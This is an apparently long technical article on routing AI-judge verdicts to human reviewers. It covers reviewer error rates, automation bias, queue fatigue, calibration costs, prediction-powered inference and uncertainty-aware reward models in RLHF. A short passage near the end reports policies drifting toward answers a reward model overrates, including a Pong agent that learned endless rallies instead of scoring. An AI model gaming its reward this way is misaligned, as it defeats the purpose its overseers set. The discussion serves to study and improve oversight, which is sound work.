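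Whether review was worthwhile depends on how often the judge would have been wrong on the same 30% of cases. If it would have been wrong on 35% of them, accepting all its verdicts would have given a total error of 14%, and review lowers that by 4.5 points. If it would have been wrong on only 15%, the total error would have been 8%, and review raises it by 1.5 points.

Reviewer error also lowers the confidence threshold that Chow's rule sets from the costs of reviews and errors. If a review costs c times as much as an error and the reviewer is wrong with probability h, escalation is worthwhile only when the judge's confidence is below 1 − c − h. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.8 for a perfect reviewer and 0.6 for one who is wrong 20% of the time.

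Some published systems assume that reviewers make no mistakes. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) train a small model to predict which of a language model's content-moderation decisions are wrong, and escalate those decisions to people. Their cost formula counts every model error that reaches a reviewer as caught. It also credits each caught error twice, by leaving it out of the missed errors and then subtracting its cost. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, they report a cost of $38, against $127 for accepting every decision. But at their ratio of review cost to error cost, reviewing the 148 escalated decisions would by itself cost about $80. Crediting each caught error only once gives a total of about $123. If reviewers got 20% of the cases wrong, the total would rise to nearly $150, more than the cost of accepting every decision.

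### Why average human accuracy misleads

If reviewers are right 80% of the time in general, an operator can't use 20% as their error rate in the formula. Escalated cases are the ones that are hard for the judge, and these tend to be hard for people too.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured how reliable human reviewers are on escalated cases, using 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. People and an AI fact-checker with web search each decided whether the sentences were accurate. The AI ran 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. People took over the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower.

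| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the escalated cases, where their accuracy fell by 9 points and the AI's fell by 27. Combining the two gave 89.3% accuracy, which was higher than people or the AI achieved alone. Researchers call this human-AI complementarity. People contributed 4.2 points of the 10.7% total error, compared with the 2.8 points predicted from their average error rate. The gain over the AI may be slightly smaller on new sentences, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold from those that worked best on these sentences.

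On other tasks, people do worse than the AI even where it is unsure. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5 mini on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. On 952 test questions, people scored 49.9% by majority vote and the AI scored 68.9%. On 122 questions where the AI was least confident, people scored 28.4% and the AI scored 37.7%, so sending all of these to people would have caused more errors. The best rule for choosing between the human and AI answers, which also used people's confidence, added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's overall accuracy, and the study was far too small to confirm a gain of that size.

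The raters in both studies were crowdworkers. A careful layperson can check a fact on the web, but many of Xu and colleagues' questions were written for experts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the raters' majority answer was right 12.5% of the time. The exception was Hidden Agenda, a deception test, where people scored 83.3% and the AI scored 81.7%.

A larger experiment shows that people can correct many AI errors, but that it is hard to identify which cases to give them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including agents' plans that might be unsafe and answers that might be deceptive. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, while Sonnet was right and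 the groups wrong on 15.5%. Choosing the correct judgment whenever either was right would have given 78.0% accuracy.

Real selection rules fell far short of that. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing. Even when they used the rule that did best on each combination's test items, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 and agreement among the three raters had an AUROC of only 0.64, so neither was a reliable guide to whose answer to use.

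Human errors were less correlated with model errors (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were with each other (0.60). A person may therefore catch mistakes that another model would miss, which is a reason to put a human reviewer after the last AI judge, provided that the reviewer can do the task.

### Automation bias

The unassisted raters in these comparisons did not see the AI's answer. Reviewers in a real queue often do, which exposes them to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

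Wrong AI suggestions make experienced reviewers less accurate too, though the drop is smaller than for inexperienced ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside each. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

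Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a gentler form of help. Raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale but without Sonnet's ranking or confidence. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet had got wrong on its own, and rose by 7.3 points on the items it had got right. Even with the ranking hidden, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was correct, raters who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection task.

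These two effects mean that the candidate answers help only if Sonnet is wrong on fewer than about 31% of the cases:

gain = 7.3 × share right − 16.1 × share wrong

Escalated cases will often exceed that limit. Jain and colleagues' AI was wrong on 39.5% of the cases it passed to people, and at that rate the formula gives a loss of about 2 points. A form of help that looks harmless in a trial on ordinary cases can therefore do damage on escalated ones.

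Average accuracy can rise even when people correct fewer of the AI's errors. In the other form of help that Shi and colleagues studied, Gemini split each item into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers. Raters' overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so something other than the help may have caused some of the differences.

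Reviewers' reliability also depends on how much effort it takes to disagree. In an experiment described in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 annotators checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they were less likely to correct a wrong figure if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. A review screen that requires one click to approve but a form to object will probably discourage corrections in the same way, so accepting and rejecting the judge's verdict should take the same number of clicks.

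*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts on the outputs of an AI judge that rates teaching videos. They objected to 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and to 10% of the correct outputs. Suppose that a verdict has two possible values and the system reverses it whenever the expert objects. If the judge is wrong on a share e of the cases, the error after review is

error after review = 0.56 × e + 0.10 × (1 − e)

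Expert review lowers the error rate from 30% to 23.8% for a less accurate judge, but raises it from 10% to 14.6% for a more accurate one. The break-even point is about 18.5%, so experts who perform at this level should check only verdicts that are at least that likely to be wrong. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, but an operator can measure how often experts correct wrong verdicts and overturn correct ones on real cases, then repeat the calculation.

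### Fatigue and long queues

The escalation policy itself affects how reliable the reviewer is, because each request uses some of the reviewer's attention and makes them more likely to approve automatically. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In a demonstration with AI agents, safety was greatest when the system escalated some actions but not all.

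For example, suppose a stricter threshold escalates another 10% of all cases. The judge would have been wrong on 15% of these and reviewers are wrong on 12%, so escalating them lowers total error by 0.3 percentage points. But if the extra work raises the reviewers' error rate by two points on the 30% of cases they already had, that adds 0.6 points. The finished dataset is then less accurate, even though the judge's accepted verdicts are more accurate.

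Human review becomes less reliable during busy periods. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer for whom every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. As the queue grows, the reviewer's best policy is to skip some drafts they would have checked on a quiet day. Queues are often longest when cases are hardest, for example at the end of a financial quarter. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) also models an escalation queue, but it assumes that human reviewers are always right and leaves fatigue under a growing backlog for later work.

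*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers may approve cases by reflex long before any visible failure. An operator who sees the queue emptying on time could mistake this for efficiency. Limiting the number of cases per reviewer and leaving the rest undecided is safer, because the operator can still see that those cases need a decision.

### Rechecking the errors of JEV and GPT-6

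An operator needs correct labels to measure reviewers' error, but labels are least dependable on disputed cases. Li and colleagues took a set of 990 cases and rechecked all 163 where JEV or GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the benchmark's label. They also rechecked 20 controls where both judges had matched the label.

The annotator, a member of the team, did the rechecking blind. For preference pairs, the researchers reshuffled the answers, and the annotator could mark both as acceptable, neither as acceptable, or the case as undecidable. The researchers had planned for a second person to repeat the whole exercise, but Claude Fable 5.1 did it instead. One of the authors decided the 39 cases on which Claude and the annotator disagreed.

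| Benchmark | One judge marked wrong: human sided with GPT-6 / JEV / neither | Both marked wrong: human sided with label / judges / neither |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 17 / 5 / 7 | 4 / 5 / 5 |
| JudgeBench | 57 / 1 / 11 | 4 / 1 / 10 |
| HaluEval | 8 / 2 / 0 | 1 / 24 / 1 |

The judges shared 26 "errors" on HaluEval, but 24 of these came from faulty labels. In 23 of those 24 cases, the answer was labeled hallucinated even though the supplied evidence supported it. A human reviewer who decided such a case correctly would also have been marked wrong. When the human decisions replaced the faulty labels, GPT-6's accuracy on the 240 HaluEval answers in the set rose from 86.7% to 98.3%.

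The results were different on JudgeBench. When only one judge matched the label, the human reviewer usually agreed with GPT-6, so most of JEV's errors there were real. When neither judge matched the label, the reviewer reached no clear decision in 10 of 15 cases. When two judges agree with each other but not with the label, this can therefore suggest a wrong label on one benchmark and an ambiguous question on another.

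An audit of physics benchmarks found even more label and grading errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 cases from three public benchmarks and attributed 148 to the benchmark or its automatic grader and only four to the models. Both audits concentrated on disputed cases, so neither measures the share of bad labels in a whole benchmark. But an operator's escalated cases are likely to include many similar disputes.

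Li and colleagues' recheck also gives a rough idea of where a single review is dependable. The human annotator and Claude agreed on 93% of the HaluEval cases, which came with evidence, and 84% of the JudgeBench cases, most of which have a correct answer. They agreed on 58% of the RewardBench cases, many of which depend on preference, so some of the disagreement is probably legitimate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the annotator and the adjudicator belonged to the research team, and that the adjudicator had seen the overall results, though not the labels or verdicts for individual cases.

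A shared marking scheme can also make people more consistent. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), human graders who applied one scoring standard to students' mathematics gave the same mark 82.0% of the time and never disagreed severely. The AI judges deviated from the human marks much more.

### Hiding the verdict and showing evidence

Hiding the judge's verdict is the best-supported defence against automation bias. Jain and colleagues showed separate groups of raters different parts of an AI fact-checker's output on low-confidence cases. When the AI was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Overall, seeing the AI's output did not measurably improve their accuracy.

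Showing only the search results and quotations from the sources worked better, raising average accuracy from 69.3% without help to 73.3%. When the AI was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing an argument for each verdict made no measurable difference.

With the evidence and a majority vote, people were 84.5% accurate on the low-confidence cases, and the combined system was 91.3% accurate. This is the study's best result, but comparing it with the system's 89.3% accuracy with unassisted people overstates the benefit of evidence, because Jain and colleagues collected the assisted ratings later, and raters from the earlier rounds could take part again with more practice. In a still later round, the system reached 90.3% with unassisted people, and evidence no longer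 made a significant difference. Showing people the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help.

Showing evidence without a recommendation is a sensible choice for new reviewers and factual questions, and the operator should test it again as the reviewers gain experience. It is less useful for judging which of two chatbot replies is better, because there may be no outside source to quote.

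After the reviewer decides, the system can compare that decision with the judge's hidden verdict, closing the case if they agree and sending it to a second person if they disagree. The system could also show the reviewer the verdict, but only after they have recorded an initial decision. Shi and colleagues suggest this design but did not test it.

### Two reviewers, or a specialist

Having two people review each case independently, with a third deciding when they disagree, can reduce error substantially. Suppose each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time on a choice between two answers, and their errors are independent. The first two are both wrong in 4% of cases and disagree in 32%. The third decides 20% of those disagreements wrongly, which adds 6.4 percentage points, so the final error is 10.4%. In the example at the start, this would lower the total error from 9.5% to 6.6% and would require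 an average of 2.32 reviews per escalated case.

Taking a majority vote among reviewers improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent, because people find the same cases difficult. Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time individually. With independent errors, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual majority, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, so it achieved about a third of the expected improvement. Reviewers also need to work without seeing each other's decisions, since a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may defer to it as readily as to an AI's.

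A specialist is the better choice when ordinary reviewers lack the necessary knowledge, because adding more people who can't solve a problem won't help. In Bachar and colleagues' system, the language model flags two kinds of doubtful case. The system sends cases with missing or ambiguous evidence, such as an unclear video frame, to a senior reviewer, and cases that the moderation policy doesn't cover to the people who can change the policy. In experiments, the flags helped predict the model's errors, but the experiments did not measure whether senior reviewers decide the flagged cases better.

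The choice between these designs depends on how often reviewers are wrong on escalated cases. An operator can estimate this by mixing test cases with carefully checked answers into the normal queue. The test cases should be about as difficult as the escalated ones and include some where the judge is confidently wrong. If reviewers get 20 of 100 test cases wrong, their true error rate is probably between 12% and 28%. Across that range, with everything else unchanged, the total error in the example at the start goes from 7.1% to 11.9%.

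## How much human labelling abstention saves

Each verdict that the system accepts saves the operator one human label. But calibration uses up human labels before the judge can start work. So do audits, in which people recheck a random sample of accepted verdicts to see whether the judge still meets its error limit. The net saving is

labels saved = coverage × new cases − calibration labels − audit labels

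With 500 calibration labels and a target of 90% agreement, Jung and colleagues' cascade accepted 55.7% of the TL;DR cases. Without audits, it saves as many labels as calibration used after about 900 new cases (500 ÷ 0.557). After 10,000 new cases, the net saving is 5,070 labels. If people recheck one in twenty accepted verdicts, offsetting the calibration labels takes about 945 cases.

The formula counts calibration labels as an added cost. In a one-off labelling job they may cost nothing extra, because the operator can calibrate on cases that need labels anyway and keep those labels in the finished dataset. The formula also measures savings against having people label every case. An operator who previously accepted every AI verdict now has to pay people to label 44.3% of the cases, which raises the cost but improves the labels.

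Each recalibration requires new human labels, so an operator who collects 500 every month needs about 900 new cases a month before abstention saves any labelling. But reusing an old threshold on a new kind of case can be worse. Badshah and colleagues set thresholds for Llama-3.1-70B on one benchmark and applied them to another, with an error limit of 10%. The RewardBench threshold accepted 91.7% of MT-Bench pairs, and 18.9% of those verdicts were wrong. The MT-Bench threshold was too strict for RewardBench, where it accepted 61.8% of pairs, while a threshold set with 200 RewardBench labels accepted 90.1%. That higher coverage would save enough human labelling to offset the 200 labels after about 700 cases.

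### How many calibration labels to buy

More calibration labels usually raise coverage, but by less and less. The table shows the labels saved on jobs of three sizes, based on Badshah and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, again with an error limit of 10%.

| Calibration labels | Coverage | Saved on 1,000 cases | Saved on 5,000 cases | Saved on 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
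| 50 | 36.0% | 310 | 1,750 | 7,150 |
| 100 | 44.2% | 342 | 2,110 | 8,740 |
| 200 | 49.9% | 299 | 2,295 | 9,780 |
| 500 | 54.1% | 41 | 2,205 | 10,320 |
| 1,000 | 54.8% | −452 | 1,740 | 9,960 |

The best choice is 100 labels for the smallest job, 200 for the middle one and 500 for the largest. SCOPE is designed to limit the error only on average over calibration sets, so an operator who needs assurance about a particular threshold should buy more labels.

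Careless calibration labelling creates more work than it saves, because random label errors make the threshold stricter. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, this judge's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 54.8% to 14.7%, and flipping 10% reduced it to 2.2%. With 1,000 calibration labels, a 5% error rate moves the break-even point from about 1,800 cases to 6,800. If a second opinion removes most labelling errors, the operator would do better to have two people label 500 cases than one person label 1,000.

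### Tighter targets, smaller savings

Coverage falls quickly as the error limit tightens. Jung and colleagues' figures below are from their test in which different models wrote the calibration answers and the test answers. The columns use different data and different kinds of guarantee, so only their general trends are comparable.

| Error limit for accepted verdicts | Jung and colleagues' cascade, Chatbot Arena | SCOPE, Llama-3.1-70B, MT-Bench | SCOPE, Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench |
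|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 91.4% | 100% | 99.1% |
| 20% | 72.1% | 95.0% | 80.2% |
| 15% | 55.4% | 79.0% | 55.6% |
| 10% | 31.8% | 54.3% | 24.6% |
| 5% | – | 7.2% | 1.8% |

For Llama-3.1-70B with 1,000 calibration labels, the break-even point is about 1,270 cases at a 15% limit, 1,840 at 10% and 13,900 at 5%.

The last few errors take many human reviews to remove because a stricter threshold also rejects many correct verdicts. If the judge's error rate exactly equals each limit, tightening the limit from 20% to 15% sends 160 more of every 1,000 cases to people and removes about 71 errors, or roughly two extra reviews per error. Going from 15% to 10% takes about four reviews per error, and from 10% to 5% about nine. An operator who knows what an error costs can stop tightening when the extra reviews cost more than the errors they prevent.

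The share of cases a judge accepts depends as much on the task as on the target. At a 10% limit, the same Llama judge accepted 93.5% of RewardBench pairs. Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for judging, accepted 99.6% of RewardBench pairs but only 38.0% of MT-Bench pairs. On the harder JudgeBench, Qwen2.5-14B accepted 11.4% and Qwen2.5-7B accepted 2.3%. If calibration took 1,000 human labels, Qwen2.5-7B would need more than 43,000 cases to save that many.

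All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can save labels at stricter limits. JEV's selective risk was 5.3% at 77% coverage. It was tested on different benchmarks, and its threshold was not set to guarantee a 5% limit, but the gap between its coverage and Llama's 7.2% is still large enough to matter.

### Limiting the error of accepted verdicts or of the whole dataset

The targets so far apply only to accepted verdicts. Someone building a dataset may care more about the error rate of the whole dataset, including the cases that people decided. If people make no mistakes, that rate is coverage times selective risk.

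If at most 10% of the accepted verdicts on MT-Bench may be wrong, Llama-3.1-70B covers 54.3% of cases, so the finished dataset would have about 5.4% errors. An operator who wants at most 5% errors in the dataset might mistakenly apply that limit to the accepted verdicts. The judge would then accept 7% of the cases, people would label the other 93%, and the dataset would have less than 0.4% errors. If the limit applied to the whole dataset, the judge could handle about half of the cases.

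An error limit on accepted verdicts still makes sense when somebody acts on each verdict separately. An error limit on the whole dataset leaves little room for reviewers' mistakes. If people label half of the cases and get a tenth of those wrong, their errors alone reach a 5% limit.

### Sharing the work between models and people

*CoAnnotating* (2023) was an early system that used a language model's uncertainty to divide annotation between the model and people. It gave no guarantee about the resulting error. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, add a guarantee for the whole dataset and a third annotator. A fast model takes the easiest cases, a slower model that reasons at length takes the middle ones, and people take the rest. The method works as follows:

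1. Compute an uncertainty score for each case, such as one minus the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer.
2. Choose two thresholds. The fast model labels cases up to the lower threshold, the reasoning model labels those between the two, and people label those above the upper one.
3. Have people label each calibration case with probability p, and count each error found as 1/p errors to make up for the unlabelled cases.
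4. For every pair of thresholds, estimate the error of the whole system and add a safety margin.
5. Among the pairs that stay within the limit, use the cheapest.

With m calibration cases, a limit ε and a 5% tolerated chance of failure, a pair passes if

average weighted error + 1.645 × s ÷ √m ≤ ε

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted errors. People's labels count as correct by definition.

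Zeng and colleagues tested HyPAC on questions with correct answers, not on preference pairs, using two small Qwen3 models and a 5% limit. They measured savings in tokens and counted each human label as 32,768 tokens, the longest output they allowed a model to produce. They also tested versions that use one model and people, following an earlier method called PAC labeling. The table shows the savings compared with having people label everything.

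| Dataset | Fast model and people | Reasoning model and people | HyPAC | HyPAC, with calibration labels counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 49.0% | 40.7% | 49.4% | 42% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 70.9% | 67.2% | 78.5% | 36% |
| MATH-L5 (harder mathematics) | 63.0% | 43.5% | 72.6% | 45% |
| Zebra-Logic (logic puzzles) | 43.8% | 45.4% | 46.1% | 21% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 62.1% | 75.3% | 86.5% | 39% |

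HyPAC's average error was between 3.3% and 4.5%, and it saved more than either one-model version on every dataset. But the published savings cover only the test cases. On MATH-500, calibration used 300 of the 500 questions, and people labelled about 270 of those. The last column spreads the saving over the whole dataset, as in a one-off job of that size, and ignores the tokens the models used on those human-labelled questions. On a much larger job with the same calibration set, the saving would approach the published figure.

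The saving also depends on the price assigned to a human label. In a separate test with API prices, Zeng and colleagues priced each expert label as 32,768 tokens at the reasoning model's rate, which for their Qwen pair comes to about 0.2 yuan, or roughly three US cents. At a more realistic price, the models' fees would hardly matter and the saving would be close to the share of cases that people don't have to label. The low price also explains why using a reasoning model can appear to lose money. When the model stated its own confidence on Zebra-Logic, combining it with people cost 22% more than using people alone, because nearly every case went to a person after the model had already used its tokens.

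Some of the remaining human work was needed only because the operator couldn't be sure how accurate the models were. The reasoning model answered 96.0% of MATH-500 correctly, so it would have met the 5% error limit without any human labels. MMLU-Redux is a better test of sharing work between models and humans, since the two models answered only 79.8% and 81.6% of its questions correctly.

The guarantee is weaker than Zeng and colleagues present it. With a single threshold, loosening it can only add errors, so the search can pick an unsafe threshold only if the strictest unsafe one also passes by luck. With two thresholds, many pairs lie just outside the safe region, and any of them could pass by luck during the search for the cheapest pair. The proof treats these pairs as if they lay on one line, like single thresholds. It also assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the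 fast one at every level of uncertainty. The safety margin relies on a normal approximation, and in Zeng and colleagues' comparison the error that should have stayed within the limit in 95% of runs occasionally exceeded it. The average errors suggest that these problems did little harm here.

Leaving out the margin does much more harm. Zeng and colleagues also tested a version of CoAnnotating that picks the cheapest thresholds whose average calibration error is within 5%, with no margin. Its error exceeded that limit on all three benchmarks in the comparison.

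### When only the average matters

Leaderboards and product tests often need only an average, such as the share of prompts on which a new model beats the old one. Estimating it takes far fewer human labels than deciding every case. About 1,070 randomly chosen human verdicts are enough to estimate a win rate to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, whether there are 10,000 pairs or a million. An escalation system with 55.7% coverage would send 44,300 of 100,000 pairs to people.

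Dropping the undecided cases can also distort the average. If the new model wins 60% of the accepted pairs and 45% of the others, its overall win rate is 53%, but an operator who looks only at accepted verdicts would report 60%.

Averaging all the judge's verdicts avoids that problem but includes the judge's errors. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with people in 90% of cases can put a model's score ten points too high or too low. If it errs in opposite directions for two models, it can rank them wrongly even when they are almost 20 points apart. A weak judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the questions have two possible answers and the evaluated models are right whenever the judge is. Each model then disagrees with the judge only on questions the judge got wrong, and better models disagree more often, so the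 judge gives them lower scores.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average with a small random sample of human labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the general method in 2023. The operator runs the judge on many cases, has people label a few others that the judge has also scored, and adds the average difference:

estimate = average judge score on unlabelled cases + average of (human score − judge score) on labelled cases

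Suppose the judge passes 76% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 randomly chosen answers that people also checked, the judge passes 78% and people pass 71%. The correction is −7 points, so the estimate is 69%. This estimate has no systematic error, however biased the judge is, because the random sample measures the bias.

A poor judge can make the corrected estimate noisier than the human labels alone. A tuned version therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, λ, which shrinks towards zero when the judge's scores say little about the human ones. With the best λ and plenty of judge scores, the labels needed for a given precision are

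labels with the judge ÷ labels without it = 1 − ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the labels, and 0.9 saves 81%.

Even recent judges can save few human labels on everyday preferences. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of human preferences on about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers. If both sides win equally often and the judge's errors are balanced, the correlation between its choices and the human ones is 2 × 0.683 − 1, or 0.37. That saves about 13% of the labels, reducing the sample needed for a three-point margin of error from about 1,070 pairs to 920. Much of the judge's disagreement with humans probably comes from disagreement among the users themselves, which a better judge can't remove.

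### Why the saving often stops at half

Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels by more than half, however many judge scores the operator collects.

The correlation determines the limit. Suppose the evaluated model answers 90% of questions correctly, and three judges each grade 90% of its answers correctly. The table shows how many human labels, combined with each judge, give the same precision as 1,000 human labels alone.

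| Judge | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Passes no wrong answers, but fails one in nine right answers | 556 |
| Misgrades 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong answers | 610 |
| Passes every answer | 1,000 |

All three judges agree with people equally often, but the last one saves nothing because its grades don't vary with the quality of the answers. The first judge is the best possible at this accuracy. If a model is right on a share b of questions, and the judge's grades are right no more often than that and positively correlated with human grades, the labels needed can't fall below 1/(2b) of the original number. This fraction approaches one half as the model approaches a perfect score. For a model that is right 60% of the time, such a judge saves at most a sixth of the labels.

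The theorem assumes that each human score is either right or wrong and that people label a random sample of cases. It also requires the estimate to be unbiased, so an operator who tolerates some bias can use fewer labels. The main version assumes that the judge gives yes-or-no grades, though Dorner and colleagues prove a slightly weaker limit for judges that give graded scores.

The most important condition is that the judge is no better than the evaluated model. A strong judge grading a weak model can save much more. If the model is right on 60% of questions and the judge misgrades 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, about 200 human labels combined with the judge's grades estimate the model's accuracy as precisely as 1,000 human labels alone. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, savings of more than half were rare and appeared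 only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

Developers testing a new frontier model are in the hardest position because they may have no judge clearly better than the model. The limit may not restrict them if grading is easier than answering, for example when the judge has a reference answer or can run the code. It may not apply at all to preference pairs, where GPT-5.2's 68.3% agreement is higher than the 50% win rate of two evenly matched models. Even so, the low correlation keeps the saving well below half.

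### Choosing which cases people label

The theorem assumes that people label a random sample, so it does not apply when the judge's confidence determines which cases they label. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) traces this approach to Zrnic and Candès, who called it active statistical inference. Gligorić and colleagues later used a language model's stated confidence to choose the cases.

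Labelling only the doubtful cases would bias the average, because the judge makes more errors there than elsewhere. Instead, the operator gives each case i a probability πᵢ of getting a human label, higher for doubtful cases, and divides each correction by that probability:

estimate = average over all cases of [judge score + (human score − judge score) ÷ πᵢ]

The correction is zero for cases without a human label, so a confident case that had a 5% chance of being labelled counts 20 times when people label it. This makes up for the 19 similar cases they didn't see.

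An operator with an escalation system already has most of the labels needed to estimate an average for the whole workload. People label every escalated case, so the probability that such a case is labelled is 1. If audits cover a random 5% of accepted verdicts, the probability for each accepted verdict is 0.05. Weighting each label by the inverse of its probability gives an unbiased estimate without further labelling.

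This approach can save more than half of the labels if the judge's confidence shows where its errors are. In the earlier example, the model is right on 90% of questions and the judge misgrades 10% of its answers. Suppose all the judge's errors fall in a quarter of the cases, and its confidence identifies that quarter exactly. If people label only cases from that quarter, about 280 labels match the precision of 1,000 random ones without a judge. When people labelled randomly chosen cases alongside the judge, the minimum was 556.

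Real confidence scores are much less precise. JEV's pooled results allow a rough estimate of the saving. JEV was wrong on about 2% of the verdicts with a confidence of 1, 10% of those with a confidence of at least 0.9 but below 1, and 32% of the rest. The most efficient plan samples each group at a rate proportional to the square root of its error rate. For an untuned correction, this takes about a quarter fewer human labels than random sampling.

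A judge's misleading confidence scores can make the estimate worse. If people label the error-prone quarter in the example at half the average rate, the few errors they find get large weights, and it takes more than 2,000 human labels to match the estimate from 1,000 random ones. Giving every case a reasonable minimum chance of being labelled limits this risk.

*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the choice to several judges. Its method sends each case to a suitable set of models, then uses the remaining uncertainty to choose which cases humans label, all within one budget. On leaderboards, earlier votes may determine which two models are compared next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most existing methods don't account for this, and proposes one that does.

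A simpler plan may capture much of the gain. The operator can sort the cases into groups by judge score, have people label a random sample from each group, and weight the results by group size. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) separates the benefit of choosing cases well from the benefit of correcting the average afterwards, and recommends starting with the choice of cases. The operator should add a further correction only if there is evidence that it improves the result enough to justify its full cost.

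## Reward models that ask for a second opinion during training

Human labels also go into training language models, and a reward model that notices its own uncertainty can decide where they are needed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people label a set of preference pairs, and a reward model learns from them to predict which answers people like. The language model in training, called the policy, then goes through many rounds of four steps:

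1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores the answers.
3. The training algorithm computes each answer's advantage, such as its reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

The policy's answers change with every round, but the reward model has usually been trained on a fixed set of pairs. As in training against an AI judge, answers that the reward model overrates become more common, including kinds that were not in its training pairs. Many systems penalise the policy for moving far from the original model, which slows this drift but does not stop it.

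In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a policy to play Pong using simulated preference labels. When all the labels came from the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on endlessly.

If the reward model can detect that an answer is unfamiliar, the system can get a second opinion on it or give its reward less weight.

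### A router between a reward model and a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a system that sends comparisons to a strong LLM judge when its reward model is uncertain. Their reward model is a preference model, which takes a prompt with two answers and predicts the difference in reward between them. They trained it on 6,766 human-labelled pairs, showing it each pair in both orders.

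The preference model's last layer is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain further from its training data. It gives each pair an uncertainty u:

u = √(1 + λ × φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of 4,096 features computed from the pair, and λ is a constant set to 10. The matrix Σ records which combinations of features the training pairs covered. Each training pair shrinks Σ in the direction of its own features, so a pair that resembles many training pairs has a small φᵀΣφ and a u close to 1. Less familiar pairs have a higher u.

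The predicted reward difference is the layer's raw output divided by u. A raw difference of 2 becomes 1.54 when u is 1.3, so predictions for unfamiliar pairs are already slightly more cautious.

If u exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, which picks an answer or declares a tie. The system then replaces the predicted difference with +2 if R1 picked the first answer, −2 if it picked the second, or 0 for a tie. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual way of turning rewards into preferences, a difference of d means that people prefer the first answer with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 88% when d is 2.

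The router uses only u, which reflects gaps in what the preference model has learned, not disagreement among people. If two answers are equally good and of a familiar kind, the preference model predicts a difference near zero, but the router doesn't send them to a stronger judge because it could add little.

The advantage of answer i in a group of K answers needs only reward differences:

advantage of i = sum of (reward of i − reward of j) over the other answers j ÷ (K − 1)

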